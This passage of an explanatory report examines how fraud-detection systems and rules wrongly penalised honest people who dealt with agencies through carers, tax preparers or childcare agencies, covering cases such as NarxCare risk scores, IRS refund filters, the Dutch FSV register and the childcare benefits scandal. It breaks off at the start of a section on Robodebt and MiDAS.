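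The department had a legitimate reason to check, because the law limits the benefit to people with low earnings. Many carers had exceeded the limit, so the alerts were often accurate. But the department let overpayments continue until they became large debts. Benefits and Work's *Government to review ten years of carer's allowance overpayments* quotes a woman who said she "was made to feel like a thief" after she unknowingly built up a debt of £14,000 while caring for her daughter. At the 2025 rate, that is more than three years of the allowance.

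Liz Sayce, a disability policy expert, led an independent review of Carer's Allowance overpayments, which the government published in November 2025. She concluded that the main cause was a faulty system that prevented carers from reporting their earnings properly, rather than widespread mistakes by carers, according to Centre for Care's *Carer's Allowance overpayments inquiry* (2025). The BBC's *Review of unpaid carer debts announced after damning report* says the official guidance was unclear from 2015 until the summer of 2025. Part of the problem was how officials averaged earnings that varied from week to week.

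DWP's *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer's Allowance* counts 212,000 earnings-related overpayments in England and Wales between 2015 and September 2025, affecting 185,000 carers. The department will review all of them, though it expects the problem to have affected relatively few. DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* says that some people may get refunds. By April 2026 the government had fully or partly accepted 38 of Sayce's 40 recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026). Better software for telling helpers from fraud rings would not have helped these carers, who needed clear rules and a prompt letter.

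### Two sick dogs

American states keep databases of the opioids and other controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense to each patient. The databases are meant to prevent overdoses and expose "doctor shopping", in which a patient gets the same drug from several doctors who don't know about each other. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advises doctors to check them before prescribing opioids.

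Software condenses the records into a score. According to KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, the overdose risk score in Bamboo Health's NarxCare draws on how many doctors have prescribed drugs to a patient, how many pharmacies the patient has used, and the doses. The company also collects data from sources such as health and court records to refine its predictions, according to the law review article *Dosing Discrimination*.

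In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in Wired a patient named Kathryn, who was in hospital with severe pain from endometriosis when staff stopped her opioids. Her gynaecologist then dismissed her because of a high NarxCare score. The report is reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI may have caused harm. A later article by Szalavitz in the same collection explains that Kathryn owned two retrievers with medical problems, and that their prescriptions were under her name. A database of human patients had no separate entry for a dog, so Kathryn appeared to be getting drugs from additional prescribers, although she wasn't doctor shopping.

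Kathryn also had a prescription for a benzodiazepine, a sedative that is riskier when combined with opioids, which may have raised her score too. Bamboo Health doesn't share its formula, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the dogs' medicines contributed. A pharmacy should normally record a father's medicine under his own name even if his daughter collects it, so this kind of mix-up is probably rarer when people care for other people than when they care for pets.

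A high score can also reflect treatment that protects the patient, such as addiction medicine that reduces the risk of overdose. Szalavitz describes a man with a high score whose pharmacies repeatedly refused to fill his prescription for this medicine. The CDC has warned that doctors have dismissed patients because of prescription data. These reports show that the harm occurs, but its rate is unknown, both overall and among pet owners and caregivers.

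Bamboo Health says it keeps validating its algorithm but didn't answer KFF Health News's questions about accuracy. Researchers have tested a different score, from the medical records company Epic. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has 'Too Many False Alarms'* reports that, of 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder, Epic's system had rated only 185 (about 8%) as high risk.

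## Tax preparers: one filer behind many returns

Caregivers usually act for one or two people, while a tax preparer may act for several hundred and file most of their returns within a few weeks in spring.

Suppose a preparer in a small American town files 400 returns between February and April. She uses one tax program on two office computers that share an internet connection. Many of her clients work at the same hospital and claim similar deductions, partly because she asks everyone the same questions. A couple and their three adult children have their refunds paid into one family account.

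A refund-fraud ring can leave a record similar to a tax preparer's. It files early in the season under stolen names, invents wages and tax payments, and collects the refunds before the real taxpayers file.

| Evidence | Honest preparer | Refund-fraud ring |
|---|---|---|
| Device and internet address | The same for hundreds of returns | The same for many returns, unless the ring rotates them |
| Deductions | Similar, because the clients have similar jobs | Similar, because the ring repeats figures that worked |
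| Wages and tax withheld | Agree with employers' records | Often invented |
| Refund accounts | Mostly one per household | A few accounts for many names, or new accounts opened for the purpose |
| Taxpayer's answer to a letter | She knows who filed her return | She knows nothing about the return |

Devices and deductions are therefore weak evidence of fraud. Employers' records and taxpayers' answers are much stronger, but they take longer to collect, and most people expect their refund within three weeks.

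### Returns that name the helper

Unlike the unemployment form at the library, American tax returns have a field for a helper. Anyone who prepares federal returns for pay must get an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sign each return and enter the number on it. This lets the IRS attribute all 400 returns to one known office and compare them with the office's returns from the previous year.

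Volunteer tax clinics, which prepare returns for free on a few shared laptops, enter a site number instead. The IRS also tells volunteers that refunds may go only to an account in the taxpayer's name, never to a volunteer's or partner organisation's account, so a clinic that follows this rule looks very different from a ring that collects the refunds itself.

A "ghost" preparer takes payment for preparing a return but doesn't sign it. He may print the return for the client to post, or submit it as if the client had prepared it. If he submits returns this way for many clients, the IRS receives dozens of supposedly self-prepared returns from one machine. A retired bookkeeper who does her neighbours' returns for free produces the same pattern without breaking any rule, because only paid preparers need a preparer tax identification number.

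The number identifies the preparer but doesn't show that he is honest or competent. The National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, has recommended that Congress let the agency set minimum standards for paid preparers, according to the Taxpayer Advocacy Panel.

### Three refunds to one account

In 2011, more than 65,300 bank accounts received over 949,000 tax refunds, an average of more than 14 each, according to *Split Tax Refunds*, an announcement by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. Since January 2015, the IRS has paid no more than three refunds electronically into any one account. It sends any further refunds as paper cheques, which take about four weeks, according to the IRS's *Direct deposit limits*.

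According to The Tax Adviser (2014), the IRS limit on direct deposit of refunds is meant to make it harder for criminals to collect many refunds and to stop preparers from taking their fees out of clients' refunds through their own accounts. Erb, in *IRS Imposes New Limits On Tax Refunds By Direct Deposit*, adds that preparers also may not open a joint account with a client to get paid.

The accounting firm CLA warned in *Direct Deposit Limits* that the rule could affect parents and children who share an account. The hospital family's fourth refund would arrive late, but nobody would have to prove their innocence. The rule is much milder than a fraud flag and doesn't require judging who is honest. It may have become harder on families in 2026, when the IRS began phasing out paper cheques and people without valid bank details waited about six weeks for a cheque.

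*Feitenrelaas projectcode 1043* (2020), an official history by the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, describes how in 2007 the agency listed every bank account linked to provisional refunds for more than four people. It held back payments to those accounts while it wrote to the taxpayers, which could take weeks. Since December 2013 the agency's systems have prevented several people from registering the same account.

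### How often the IRS filters are wrong

The IRS keeps the exact rules of its fraud filters secret, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes what happens to a flagged return. If the filters suspect identity theft, the IRS holds the return and sends the taxpayer a letter requiring her to prove who she is and confirm the information on the return. Confirming it may be hard if she paid a preparer and never read the return closely. If the filters suspect false figures, IRS staff generally compare the income and tax withheld with outside records, such as the wage statements that employers submit. The filters for false figures can still delay a return that has passed the identity check.

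Between 1 January and 18 April 2026, the IRS's identity-theft filters stopped about 2.6 million returns. The IRS released the refunds for about 1.2 million of them, 887,000 after the taxpayers verified their identities and 269,000 after it checked its own records, so at least 44% of the flags were wrong. It had confirmed identity theft in only 59,000 cases, or about 2%. The remaining 1.4 million must include thieves who will never respond and honest people who had not yet responded, in unknown proportions.

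The wrongly flagged returns were less than 1% of the 140 million that the IRS received, but because refund theft is rare, they still made up nearly half of the flags.

In the same period of 2025, the IRS released about 33% of 2.3 million flagged returns. The share rose in 2026 mostly because the IRS cleared far more returns without contacting the taxpayer than the 24,000 it cleared that way in 2025. The increase is partly good news, since those taxpayers got their refunds without having to do anything.

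By mid-April 2026, the filters for false figures had stopped about 218,000 returns, and the IRS had cleared 28% of them. A year earlier, it had cleared 42% of 250,000. Either the filters improved or the checks became slower. Elsewhere, the same report gives a figure of 896,000 returns suspended by these filters, so the 28% may be based on only some of the suspended returns.

Staff answered 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the identity check phone line in the 2026 season. Suspended returns of all kinds, including those with simple errors, left 1.1 million people waiting longer than normal for their refunds, about five and a half weeks on average.

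Older reports by the Advocate use "false positive rate" to mean the share of flagged returns that turned out to be legitimate. In the 2019 season, this rate was 71% for the filters that look for false figures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Refund Delays Continue to Be Big Problem for IRS, Advocate Says* (2020). That year a new filter, "Filter X", stopped nearly 1.1 million more returns, and the IRS eventually paid over half of those refunds.

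For January to October 2018, the rate was 81%. A different measure, the operational rate, was 63%, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service said this understated the problem and considered about 50% generally accepted in fraud detection. The IRS agreed that its calculation of the rate needed work and began tracking new measures. These older rates are not directly comparable with the 28% from 2026, because the IRS had until October to clear returns in 2018 but only until mid-April in 2026.

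None of these figures separates preparers' clients from people who filed for themselves, so the published data don't show how the clients' rate compares. It could be lower, because the IRS knows which office sent the returns, or higher, because one suspicious return might draw attention to the rest.

### When the preparer is dishonest and the client doesn't know

A dishonest preparer with real clients can get past both checks. The clients can prove who they are, and their wages agree with their employers' records. The lie is often in a deduction that no employer or bank reports, such as a gift to charity.

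Suppose a woman is owed a refund of $1,000. Her preparer invents deductions that raise it to $2,500 and charges her 30% of the refund, or $750, which leaves her with $1,750. Two years later the IRS audits her, disallows the deductions and asks for $1,500 back, plus interest. She ends up with at most $250 of the $1,000 she was owed, and the preparer still has his fee.

The IRS audits the client because American law makes taxpayers responsible for their returns even if someone else prepared them. If she gave the preparer accurate information and had good reason to trust him, she may avoid a penalty, but she still owes the tax. She may also face an audit after the usual three years. The US Tax Court ruled in 2007 that a preparer's fraud lets the IRS reopen a return at any time, even if the client was innocent, but a federal appeals court disagreed in 2015.

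The client has a stronger case if she approved the return before the preparer changed it. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Harms Victims of Return Preparer Misconduct* (2012) gives the example of a preparer who changed only the bank account numbers on an otherwise accurate return, so the refund went to the wrong account. The Advocate complained that the IRS was failing to resolve such victims' accounts fully. Clients can now use an IRS affidavit, Form 14157-A, to report that a preparer filed or changed a return without their consent. To recover a stolen refund, they usually also need a police report.

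This relief depends on showing what the client approved. A client who kept a copy of the return can compare it with the one the IRS received. A ghost preparer's client may have no copy and no signature to prove that the preparer was involved.

### The Dutch fraud register

The Belastingdienst had good reason to worry about organised refund fraud. Until it tightened its controls, one person could use a single DigiD, the Dutch government login, to file returns for any number of people. Thieves did this with stolen personal details, some from lists of social workers' clients. In 2010 the authority gave its work on income-tax refund fraud the project code 1043. By 2013 it had more than 100 cases serious enough to refer to prosecutors, too many for the courts to handle. It therefore set up a team to pursue the intermediaries it suspected, whom it called "facilitators". The same team later played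 a central part in the childcare benefits scandal.

According to ministers' answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2020), the project used two codes to mark the returns it selected. Code 1043 covered risky returns, whether people had filed them alone or through a facilitator. Code 1044 covered people whose tax adviser or facilitator was involved in a criminal investigation, which made it a form of guilt by association.

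Analysts selected the returns with database searches, and an inspector reviewed them by hand. The authority assessed about 158,000 taxpayers in this way from 2010. Ministers stressed that a selected return was not necessarily fraudulent, that inspectors made every correction, and that taxpayers could send in evidence before a correction was made.

However, selection also put people on a register called FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening, or fraud signalling facility). *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021), an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, found more than 540,000 entries about at least 244,273 people. Some entries came from anonymous tips, the police or benefit offices. Others recorded only that another public body had asked for information about someone. About 1,500 entries concerned victims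 of fraud.

Until early 2018, staff also uploaded to the register, in bulk, every income-tax return the project had selected. Code 1044 belonged to the project, so these uploads must have put clients on the register because of their advisers. The register had fields for the adviser's number and the taxpayer's internet address, which staff had once used to look for links between cases.

Nobody has published how many people entered the register through an adviser. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that the authority labelled 150 to 200 advisers as facilitators and that these advisers had about 150,000 clients in total. That total is only an upper limit on how many of those clients were listed.

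When staff uploaded the selected returns, they ticked the "fraud" box for everyone by default. An employee explained that inspectors corrected about 80% of these returns because people could not prove the costs they had claimed. He accepted that an incorrect return is not necessarily fraud. A client whose adviser had invented a deduction would have no receipt, but neither would an honest person who had lost one. Inspectors made no correction to the other 20% of returns, but staff had ticked the fraud box for those people too.

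The ticks stayed because the income-tax staff generally did not record the outcomes of their investigations in FSV. When an employee added someone who was already listed, the software showed how many entries that person had. According to an internal assessment, one entry meant little, but two could be a reason to investigate. A client who stayed with the same adviser could therefore get a second entry the next year, even if an inspector had found nothing wrong the first time.

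The income-tax department stopped the bulk uploads because it had no use for them. But other parts of the authority could still consult the entries, for example when collecting debts, and being on the register counted as a sign of risk in three models for detecting VAT fraud. In 2013 the authority also used FSV data to help build its risk model for benefits. People usually didn't know they were on the register, even when an entry led the authority to question them.

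The tax authority switched FSV off on 27 February 2020, just before the press revealed its existence. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, concluded that the register had no clear purpose or adequate legal basis, contained false and outdated information, kept entries far too long and was poorly secured. In April 2022 it imposed fines totalling €3.7 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2022). That September it also declined to approve a planned temporary replacement, partly because it wanted better safeguards against carrying over false or discriminatory information from the old systems (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022). The tax authority then put the replacement on hold, according to the Dutch technology magazine Computable.

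## How suspicion of an agency became debts for its clients: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority treated childminding agencies much as it treated tax advisers. When it suspected an agency of fraud, it also suspected the agency's clients. It stopped their childcare benefits, searched their paperwork for mistakes and reclaimed whole years of payments, often over a small error. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath, gives the most detailed account of how this happened.

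### Paying first and checking later

The childcare allowance, which the Netherlands introduced in 2005, covers part of what parents spend on childcare. A parent estimates her income and the hours of care she will need, and the tax authority's Benefits department pays her in advance. She pays the rest of the bill, called the personal contribution. Parents with the lowest incomes get the largest allowances. Some parents arrange care through a childminding agency, which puts them in touch with a childminder and handles the contracts and often the application. Even when the agency handles the application, the law makes the parent responsible for its accuracy.

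Until 2011 the department's computers could check claims only after it had paid them, sometimes five years later. Honest parents could therefore end up in debt just by guessing wrong. Maaike van Tuyll, a senior official for childcare policy, told the inquiry that a parent who misjudged her hours by half an hour a day could owe €1,200 by the end of the year. About 15% of parents who met every condition still faced a high repayment demand.

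Parliament also left out a hardship clause, which would have let the authority depart from the rules in extreme cases. The Council of State, which advises the government on bills and is also the highest administrative court, had recommended one in 2004. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the authority had so many benefits to pay that it had to work like a machine.

### De Appelbloesem and the all-or-nothing rule

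In 2009 the authority investigated several large childminding agencies, among them De Appelbloesem, for offering "free" childcare. Parents paid little or no personal contribution, which broke the rules. The authority found many irregularities and considered many of them malicious. But officials knew that smooth-talking intermediaries had persuaded some parents that they did not have to pay.

The authority asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could cancel the allowance of a parent who had not paid her contribution. He advised reducing the allowance and assessing each case individually, but said a case could be made for complete cancellation. The authority chose cancellation without asking ministers to approve it, and went to court to have the choice confirmed.

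Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. Her allowance is €11,000 and her contribution is €1,000, but she pays only €600 of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she has to repay the whole €11,000, although all of it went to the childminder. If the authority scaled the allowance to the costs she had paid, it would reclaim about €367. If it asked only for the missing contribution, she would owe €400.

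The authority later applied the rule to paperwork too, so a missing signature could cost a parent a year's allowance. One member of the inquiry said some parents had to repay up to 25 times their own contribution, and the official he was questioning did not dispute it.

In November 2010 the House of Representatives asked the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies and spare parents who had acted in good faith. Henk Kamp, the minister for social affairs, replied that parents remained responsible for their applications. He said parents could sue an agency that had deceived them, but De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

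Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for the tax authority, tried to soften the rule. In late 2012 he wanted to reclaim only the unpaid contributions from De Appelbloesem's clients. Two days after his officials presented a plan for this, the Council of State upheld full cancellation in a similar case. The officials then told Weekers that he had no legal option but full cancellation, and he gave in. The authority began collecting in June 2013. Parents who wrote to the government about their debts owed between €8,000 and more than €30,000.

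### The "Bulgarian fraud" and a savings target

In spring 2013 the press exposed the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The gang had not claimed childcare allowance, but the affair embarrassed the government, and Weekers went to the Benefits department in person to tell its staff that enough was enough. He also warned parliament that tougher checks could affect law-abiding people, for instance by delaying their payments.

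The ministries then agreed a "business case" for extra checks on benefits. The authority received €25 million a year, €16.5 million of it from the childcare budget, and could hire about 100 people. It had to earn the money back every year by reducing the benefits it had awarded wrongly.

Witnesses disagreed about how binding the business case was. Weekers told the inquiry that a business case was fine unless people treated it as a target, which would make it a perverse incentive. There is good evidence that the department did treat it as a target. In December 2018, on her second day as director of Benefits, Agaath Cleyndert had to postpone 1,950 parents' objections by six weeks because the staff who should have handled them had spent the previous months on extra checks to meet the business case.

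The savings came from incorrect applications of every kind, so the department could move towards its target by cancelling the allowance of a mother with a missing signature as well as by stopping a gang. Four years after the first inquiry, another parliamentary committee concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", House of Representatives, 2024) that business cases had given agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none.

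### A team for finding facilitators

In August 2013 the tax authority set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), which pursued tax advisers and childcare agencies as suspected "facilitators" of fraud. The idea was sensible, because an agency that invents childcare for a hundred families does far more damage than one parent who overstates her hours.

The team received tips from the authority's staff and from others, including the municipal health services that inspect childcare. It visited childminders and agencies and wrote a recommendation. If it found strong evidence of fraud, it passed the case to criminal investigators. CAF could not stop benefits itself, but the Benefits department could, and until mid-2016 it often stopped them for all of an agency's clients.

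The department called its method a "soft stop". It set a future date on which the whole group's allowances would end, and parents had until then to prove that they were entitled to the money. The department treated the agency as a shared identifier and its clients as a cluster, and it stopped their payments before it had examined any of them individually.

The Ministry of Social Affairs had a similar plan for closing bad childminding agencies. In 2014 the minister, Lodewijk Asscher, approved a project that would stop payments to parents whose records contained errors, so that the agencies would lose their income. Asscher told the inquiry that he had not realised the project would work this way, although this was explicit in the plans.

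### CAF 11

The team's eleventh case concerned Dadim, a childminding agency that a municipal health service had reported twice in 2011. CAF opened its investigation in 2013 and visited childminders sixteen times late that year.

On 10 April 2014, managers in the Benefits department decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents. The person who issued the order belonged to that management team and also worked for CAF. The order form contained no adequate reason.

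CAF visited Dadim's office for the first time in late May, more than a month after the decision. The investigators then discussed the case with the prosecutors and the tax authority's criminal investigation service, and concluded there was no evidence of fraud at Dadim.

This should have removed the reason for suspecting the parents, but the department continued to check them. It asked each family for many documents and, as a matter of policy, sent no reminders. If a single piece of evidence was missing, it could demand back several years of allowance. CAF's weekly reports show that case workers doubted that parents were acting in good faith or could prove their claims. Parents could object, but the department handled objections slowly, and the people who handled them were not independent of those who had made the original decision.

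A family could therefore owe thousands of euros because of a suspicion about Dadim that investigators had already dropped. The department's records showed faults in the family's paperwork, but not why anyone had looked at it. Without the suspicion, the department would probably not have demanded so many documents. Many parents did not know Dadim was under investigation, so they could not have explained the demands.

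People inside and outside the authority pointed this out. In March 2017 the Benefits department's technical coordinator, who advised on the law, recommended compensating the parents, but the department's managers refused. In August the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported that the department had treated 232 of the families disproportionately harshly. By then the Council of State had also condemned how the department had stopped the payments.

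Eric Wiebes, who had succeeded Weekers, nevertheless told parliament the next month that there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. At the inquiry he called this answer idiotic. His successor, Menno Snel, thought CAF 11 was an isolated case. Snel and the head of the tax authority did not realise until June 2019 that the department had wrongly treated the parents as potential fraudsters. That summer they learned of similar problems in other CAF cases. The inquiry found that CAF's investigations of childcare agencies hardly ever led to criminal proceedings but often led the department to stop parents' benefits.

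### "80% wrong, 20% correct"

Senior officials knew that this approach would harm innocent people. In February 2014 Hans Blokpoel, who ran CAF, told the authority's anti-fraud managers that 80% of the clients in its cases were "bad" and 20% "good". Peter Veld, the head of the tax authority, accepted the approach anyway. The managers agreed to raise the matter with politicians, but it stayed on their to-do list for a long time and then disappeared. Wiebes could not remember anyone telling him about it.

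No figures supported the 80%. Blokpoel told the inquiry that the numbers were an assumption he had meant as a warning. But once the managers had accepted them, the numbers served as an estimate of precision for every agency that CAF suspected.

If the estimate had been right for Dadim, about 60 of the 302 parents would have been innocent. That would be a higher hit rate than most of the fraud filters in American benefits and tax offices achieved, although those offices also withheld money from people they had wrongly flagged. A single estimate also doesn't account for differences between agencies. The owner of De Appelbloesem had committed fraud, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Dadim had.

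The word "bad" also lumped together people who had cheated and people whose records were incomplete. When the Ministry of Social Affairs planned its own project, it already knew that about 80% of childminding agencies had no timesheets. A check that required timesheets would therefore find fault with most parents, including those at agencies where nobody had cheated. Officials who expected 80% to be "wrong" could easily have taken that result as confirmation.

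At the same time, the managers lowered the standard for stopping benefits from "serious doubt" to "reasonable doubt". Gerard Blankestijn, then director of Benefits, told the inquiry that staff were under great pressure to tackle fraud, which he believed was very widespread.

### "Malice or gross negligence"

A parent who had to repay her allowance could normally ask for a personal repayment plan based on her income. After two years she could stop paying, although for another three years the authority could keep other benefits and tax refunds to reduce what she still owed.

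If the authority thought the debt had probably resulted from malice or gross negligence, it refused the parent a personal payment plan and demanded the full amount in 24 equal monthly instalments. The mother who owed €11,000 would pay about €458 a month, compared with, say, €50 under a personal plan. If she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Debt counsellors could also refuse to help her, and other organisations treated people labelled malicious or grossly negligent as fraudsters.

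The authority refused about two thirds of requests for personal plans on these grounds. Often a single official made the decision. A common reason was that a parent had reported late that her childcare had stopped. This may be careless, but it is weak evidence of intent to defraud.

The size of the debt also counted against people. The authority used a financial threshold when it looked for malice or gross negligence, and officials later explained that this was one reason the label fell mostly on people with childcare debts. An official memo from February 2016 proposed automatically giving the label to every parent who owed more than €3,000 in childcare allowance, so that staff could quickly clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans. The inquiry could not establish whether the department had carried this out.

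This reasoning was circular. The all-or-nothing rule could turn a small mistake into a large debt, and the authority could then treat the large debt as a sign of bad intentions. The rule hurt the poorest parents most, because they received the largest allowances and so had the most to repay.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people. It later checked a random sample and found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by present-day criteria. In some cases staff had recorded no proper reason, in others they had no clear evidence, and in others they had not told the parent the grounds. Some of these people may still have been dishonest, because a missing reason shows only a fault in the authority's file. But the authority had severely penalised thousands of people without a case it could defend.

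### The court rulings

Parents could appeal to the administrative courts, but the Council of State often ruled against them. Its judgments in August 2011, 2012 and 2014 supported the all-or-nothing rule. The court read the law as requiring full repayment, so it held that it did not have to consider whether reclaiming a whole year's allowance was out of proportion to the parent's mistake.

Legal scholars disagree about how much choice the authority had. Professor Marseille, an expert on administrative law, told the inquiry that the courts would certainly have accepted a milder policy if the authority had adopted one at the start. Professor Zijlstra, who studied the rulings for the inquiry, thought this conceivable but unlikely, because the court had treated the main parts of the rule as binding. Michiel Scheltema, a former government adviser on administrative law, argued that the authority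 should have reinterpreted the law before the courts did, since it could more easily see how the rule was affecting people.

The committee concluded that the rule did not follow explicitly from the law. The authority had chosen a strict reading, the court had approved it, and the authority had then treated that approval as a reason it could not change course.

Ministers had chances to break this circle. In November 2014 Wiebes asked in the margin of a memo why parents had to repay everything when only the contribution was missing. The tax authority sent the Ministry of Social Affairs a proposal to change the law, and Wiebes promised to call Asscher if the ministry's officials refused. They refused in January 2015, but nobody told Wiebes, so he never called. Asscher said the proposal had not reached him.

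On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned its earlier reading of the law and ended the all-or-nothing approach. Two weeks earlier, Snel and his colleague at Social Affairs had decided to work out a proportionate rule, which took effect on 25 December. The court changed its interpretation before the new rule took effect, which suggests that the old law left room for a milder approach, as Marseille had argued.

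### What the algorithm did

The tax authority used risk-detection software, but the software did not choose the parents in CAF 11. Many accounts of the scandal still blame an algorithm. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), for example, attributes about 26,000 false accusations of deliberate fraud to a policy that relied on such software.

The authority's risk-classification model was self-learning, meaning it derived the typical features of an incorrect application from past examples of correct and incorrect ones. It used several dozen indicators. Employees then checked the applications it selected and could ask applicants for more documents.

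One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality, from at least March 2016 until October 2018, was improper and discriminatory. Two parents with equally good records could therefore have different chances of a strict check because one of them was not Dutch.

CAF used a different method. In the Dadim case, the health service raised the first suspicion, investigators visited childminders, and managers decided to stop payments to everyone on the agency's client list. None of these steps needed a model. Software that scored each parent might even have spared some of them, because it could have distinguished between clients of the same agency.

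The two methods were connected, however, because in February 2014 the authority's anti-fraud managers decided to add CAF's files to the sources they used for selecting risky people and groups. If the department marked CAF parents' applications as incorrect and the model learned from them, it could have treated similar parents as suspicious in later years. The inquiry did not establish whether this happened.

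Both methods could also lead to the same strict check and the same financial loss for a mistake. The model affected who was checked, and the all-or-nothing rule determined how much a mistake cost. Replacing the model with a fair lottery would have ended the discrimination in selection, but parents with a missing signature would still have lost a year's allowance.

The two parliamentary inquiries gave the algorithm different amounts of attention, partly because they had different tasks. The first had to study the group approach, the all-or-nothing rule and the use of "malice or gross negligence". It left blacklists and risk profiles to the data protection authority, so its emphasis on human decisions doesn't show that the model did little harm. The second inquiry examined risk profiles and found structural faults in risk-based checks that made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion.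 It also blamed flawed laws, budget cuts, failures by the courts and tough demands from MPs and journalists.

Nobody has published how many of the debts began with the model and how many with a suspected agency. Bouwmeester's figure of 26,000 is close to the number of people whom the authority wrongly accused of malice or gross negligence, and staff or fixed rules could apply that label however the person had come to their attention. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how many people were wrongly accused, but it doesn't show how many of those cases the algorithm caused. Bouwmeester mainly argues that parliament and the courts failed to restrain the government, and he sees the same failure in Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS.

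### Thirty thousand euros each

In November 2019 an advisory committee found that the authority had shown "institutional bias" against the parents in CAF 11. By Christmas Eve 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation. The cabinet soon offered compensation to other parents too. In January 2021 the cabinet resigned over the scandal.

A month earlier, it had decided to pay every affected parent €30,000 without waiting for a full investigation of their case. *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme*, a guide from the Benefits department (Toeslagen), explains who qualifies. A parent must have lost or had to repay at least €1,500 of childcare allowance without good reason, or have been refused a personal payment plan for at least that much. Its examples include parents whose payments the department stopped during a CAF investigation before assessing their evidence, and parents who had to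 repay a whole year's allowance because one month's receipt was missing. A parent who had to repay only because her income was higher than she had estimated does not qualify.

The department makes one payment of €30,000 per household. A parent can then ask for a full assessment of her file. If her losses were greater, she receives the difference, and if they were smaller, she keeps the full payment.

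The government initially expected a few thousand victims. By April 2025 about 69,400 parents had come forward, and about 44,000 have received compensation.

### Did 20,000 people receive compensation by mistake?

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents had not been victims. NRC based this on accounts from seven people closely involved in the compensation process and on internal emails and memos, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, the payments to these parents would total at least €600 million.

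The dispute is about "stop letters". The government had decided that the authority was biased if it stopped a parent's allowance without first sending a letter, because the parent then had no chance to defend herself. Parents who said they had received no letter could therefore count as victims. But officials had warned from the beginning that many of these parents had been sent letters, and that the department had a record of them. Early in 2026 government auditors confirmed that the records existed and saw no reason to doubt their accuracy. According to NRC's sources, the responsible politicians had known about the records and kept staff from using them, because they feared being accused of treating parents unfairly again.

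The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It replied that finding out how many parents had received money wrongly would require reassessing every file. It had assumed at the start that the records were incomplete, so it had decided to believe the parents. In 2025 the government had already told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that these data could not show whether anyone had been compensated wrongly. Sandra Palmen (2026), the state secretary in charge of the compensation, told parliament in July that she did not recognise the situation as NRC had described it.

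The records are strong evidence against parents who sought compensation only because they had received no letter, but weaker evidence that those parents were not victims. The department may have sent a parent a letter and then cancelled a whole year's allowance because of one missing receipt, which would still qualify her under the scheme. NRC's figure comes from people who knew the files, but nobody has checked it against them. The figure also does not affect the findings about CAF 11, where parents complained that the department had stopped everyone's payments and judged their evidence with prejudice.

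The government has no plans to reclaim the compensation it paid wrongly or to find out how much that was, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). This spares parents who told the truth another investigation, after years in which the same authority demanded proof and didn't believe them. But NRC's sources say the mistaken payments delayed help for real victims.

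Those delays continue. The finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026) reported in March that it had finished the full assessments for all parents, but many are still waiting for decisions on additional losses, such as damage to their health. One of the organisations handling these claims, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, was completing about 300 a month in September but needed to complete at least 675 to meet the government's deadline at the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026)). By October the government expected to miss the deadline, and Palmen estimated that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

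Some families also lost custody of their children. *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026), a 2 December report by the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag, attributes thousands of these removals to the scandal. The children still don't know exactly why the authorities took them away, so it is hard to say how often debt was the decisive reason. About 300 of them have asked parliament to have their files reassessed, and researchers at the University of Groningen have been ready for years to study the cases.

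## Robodebt and MiDAS: mismatched records turned into debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system both relied on data matching for individuals, not groups of accounts. They compared the pay an employer had reported for a person with what that person had told the benefit office. If the records differed, the person was given a short time to explain why, but many people never saw the request. Without an explanation, Robodebt turned the difference into a debt, and MiDAS could turn it into a finding of fraud.

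The wage records came from intermediaries, either employers or payroll firms working for them, who had compiled the records for tax purposes. Income tax depends on a worker's total pay for the year, so careless job dates have little effect on anyone's tax bill, but they can create a benefit debt years later.

### How averaging makes an honest report look false

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. She then loses her job and claims unemployment benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting each time that she earned nothing. Her employer tells the tax office, also correctly, that it paid her $26,000 that year.

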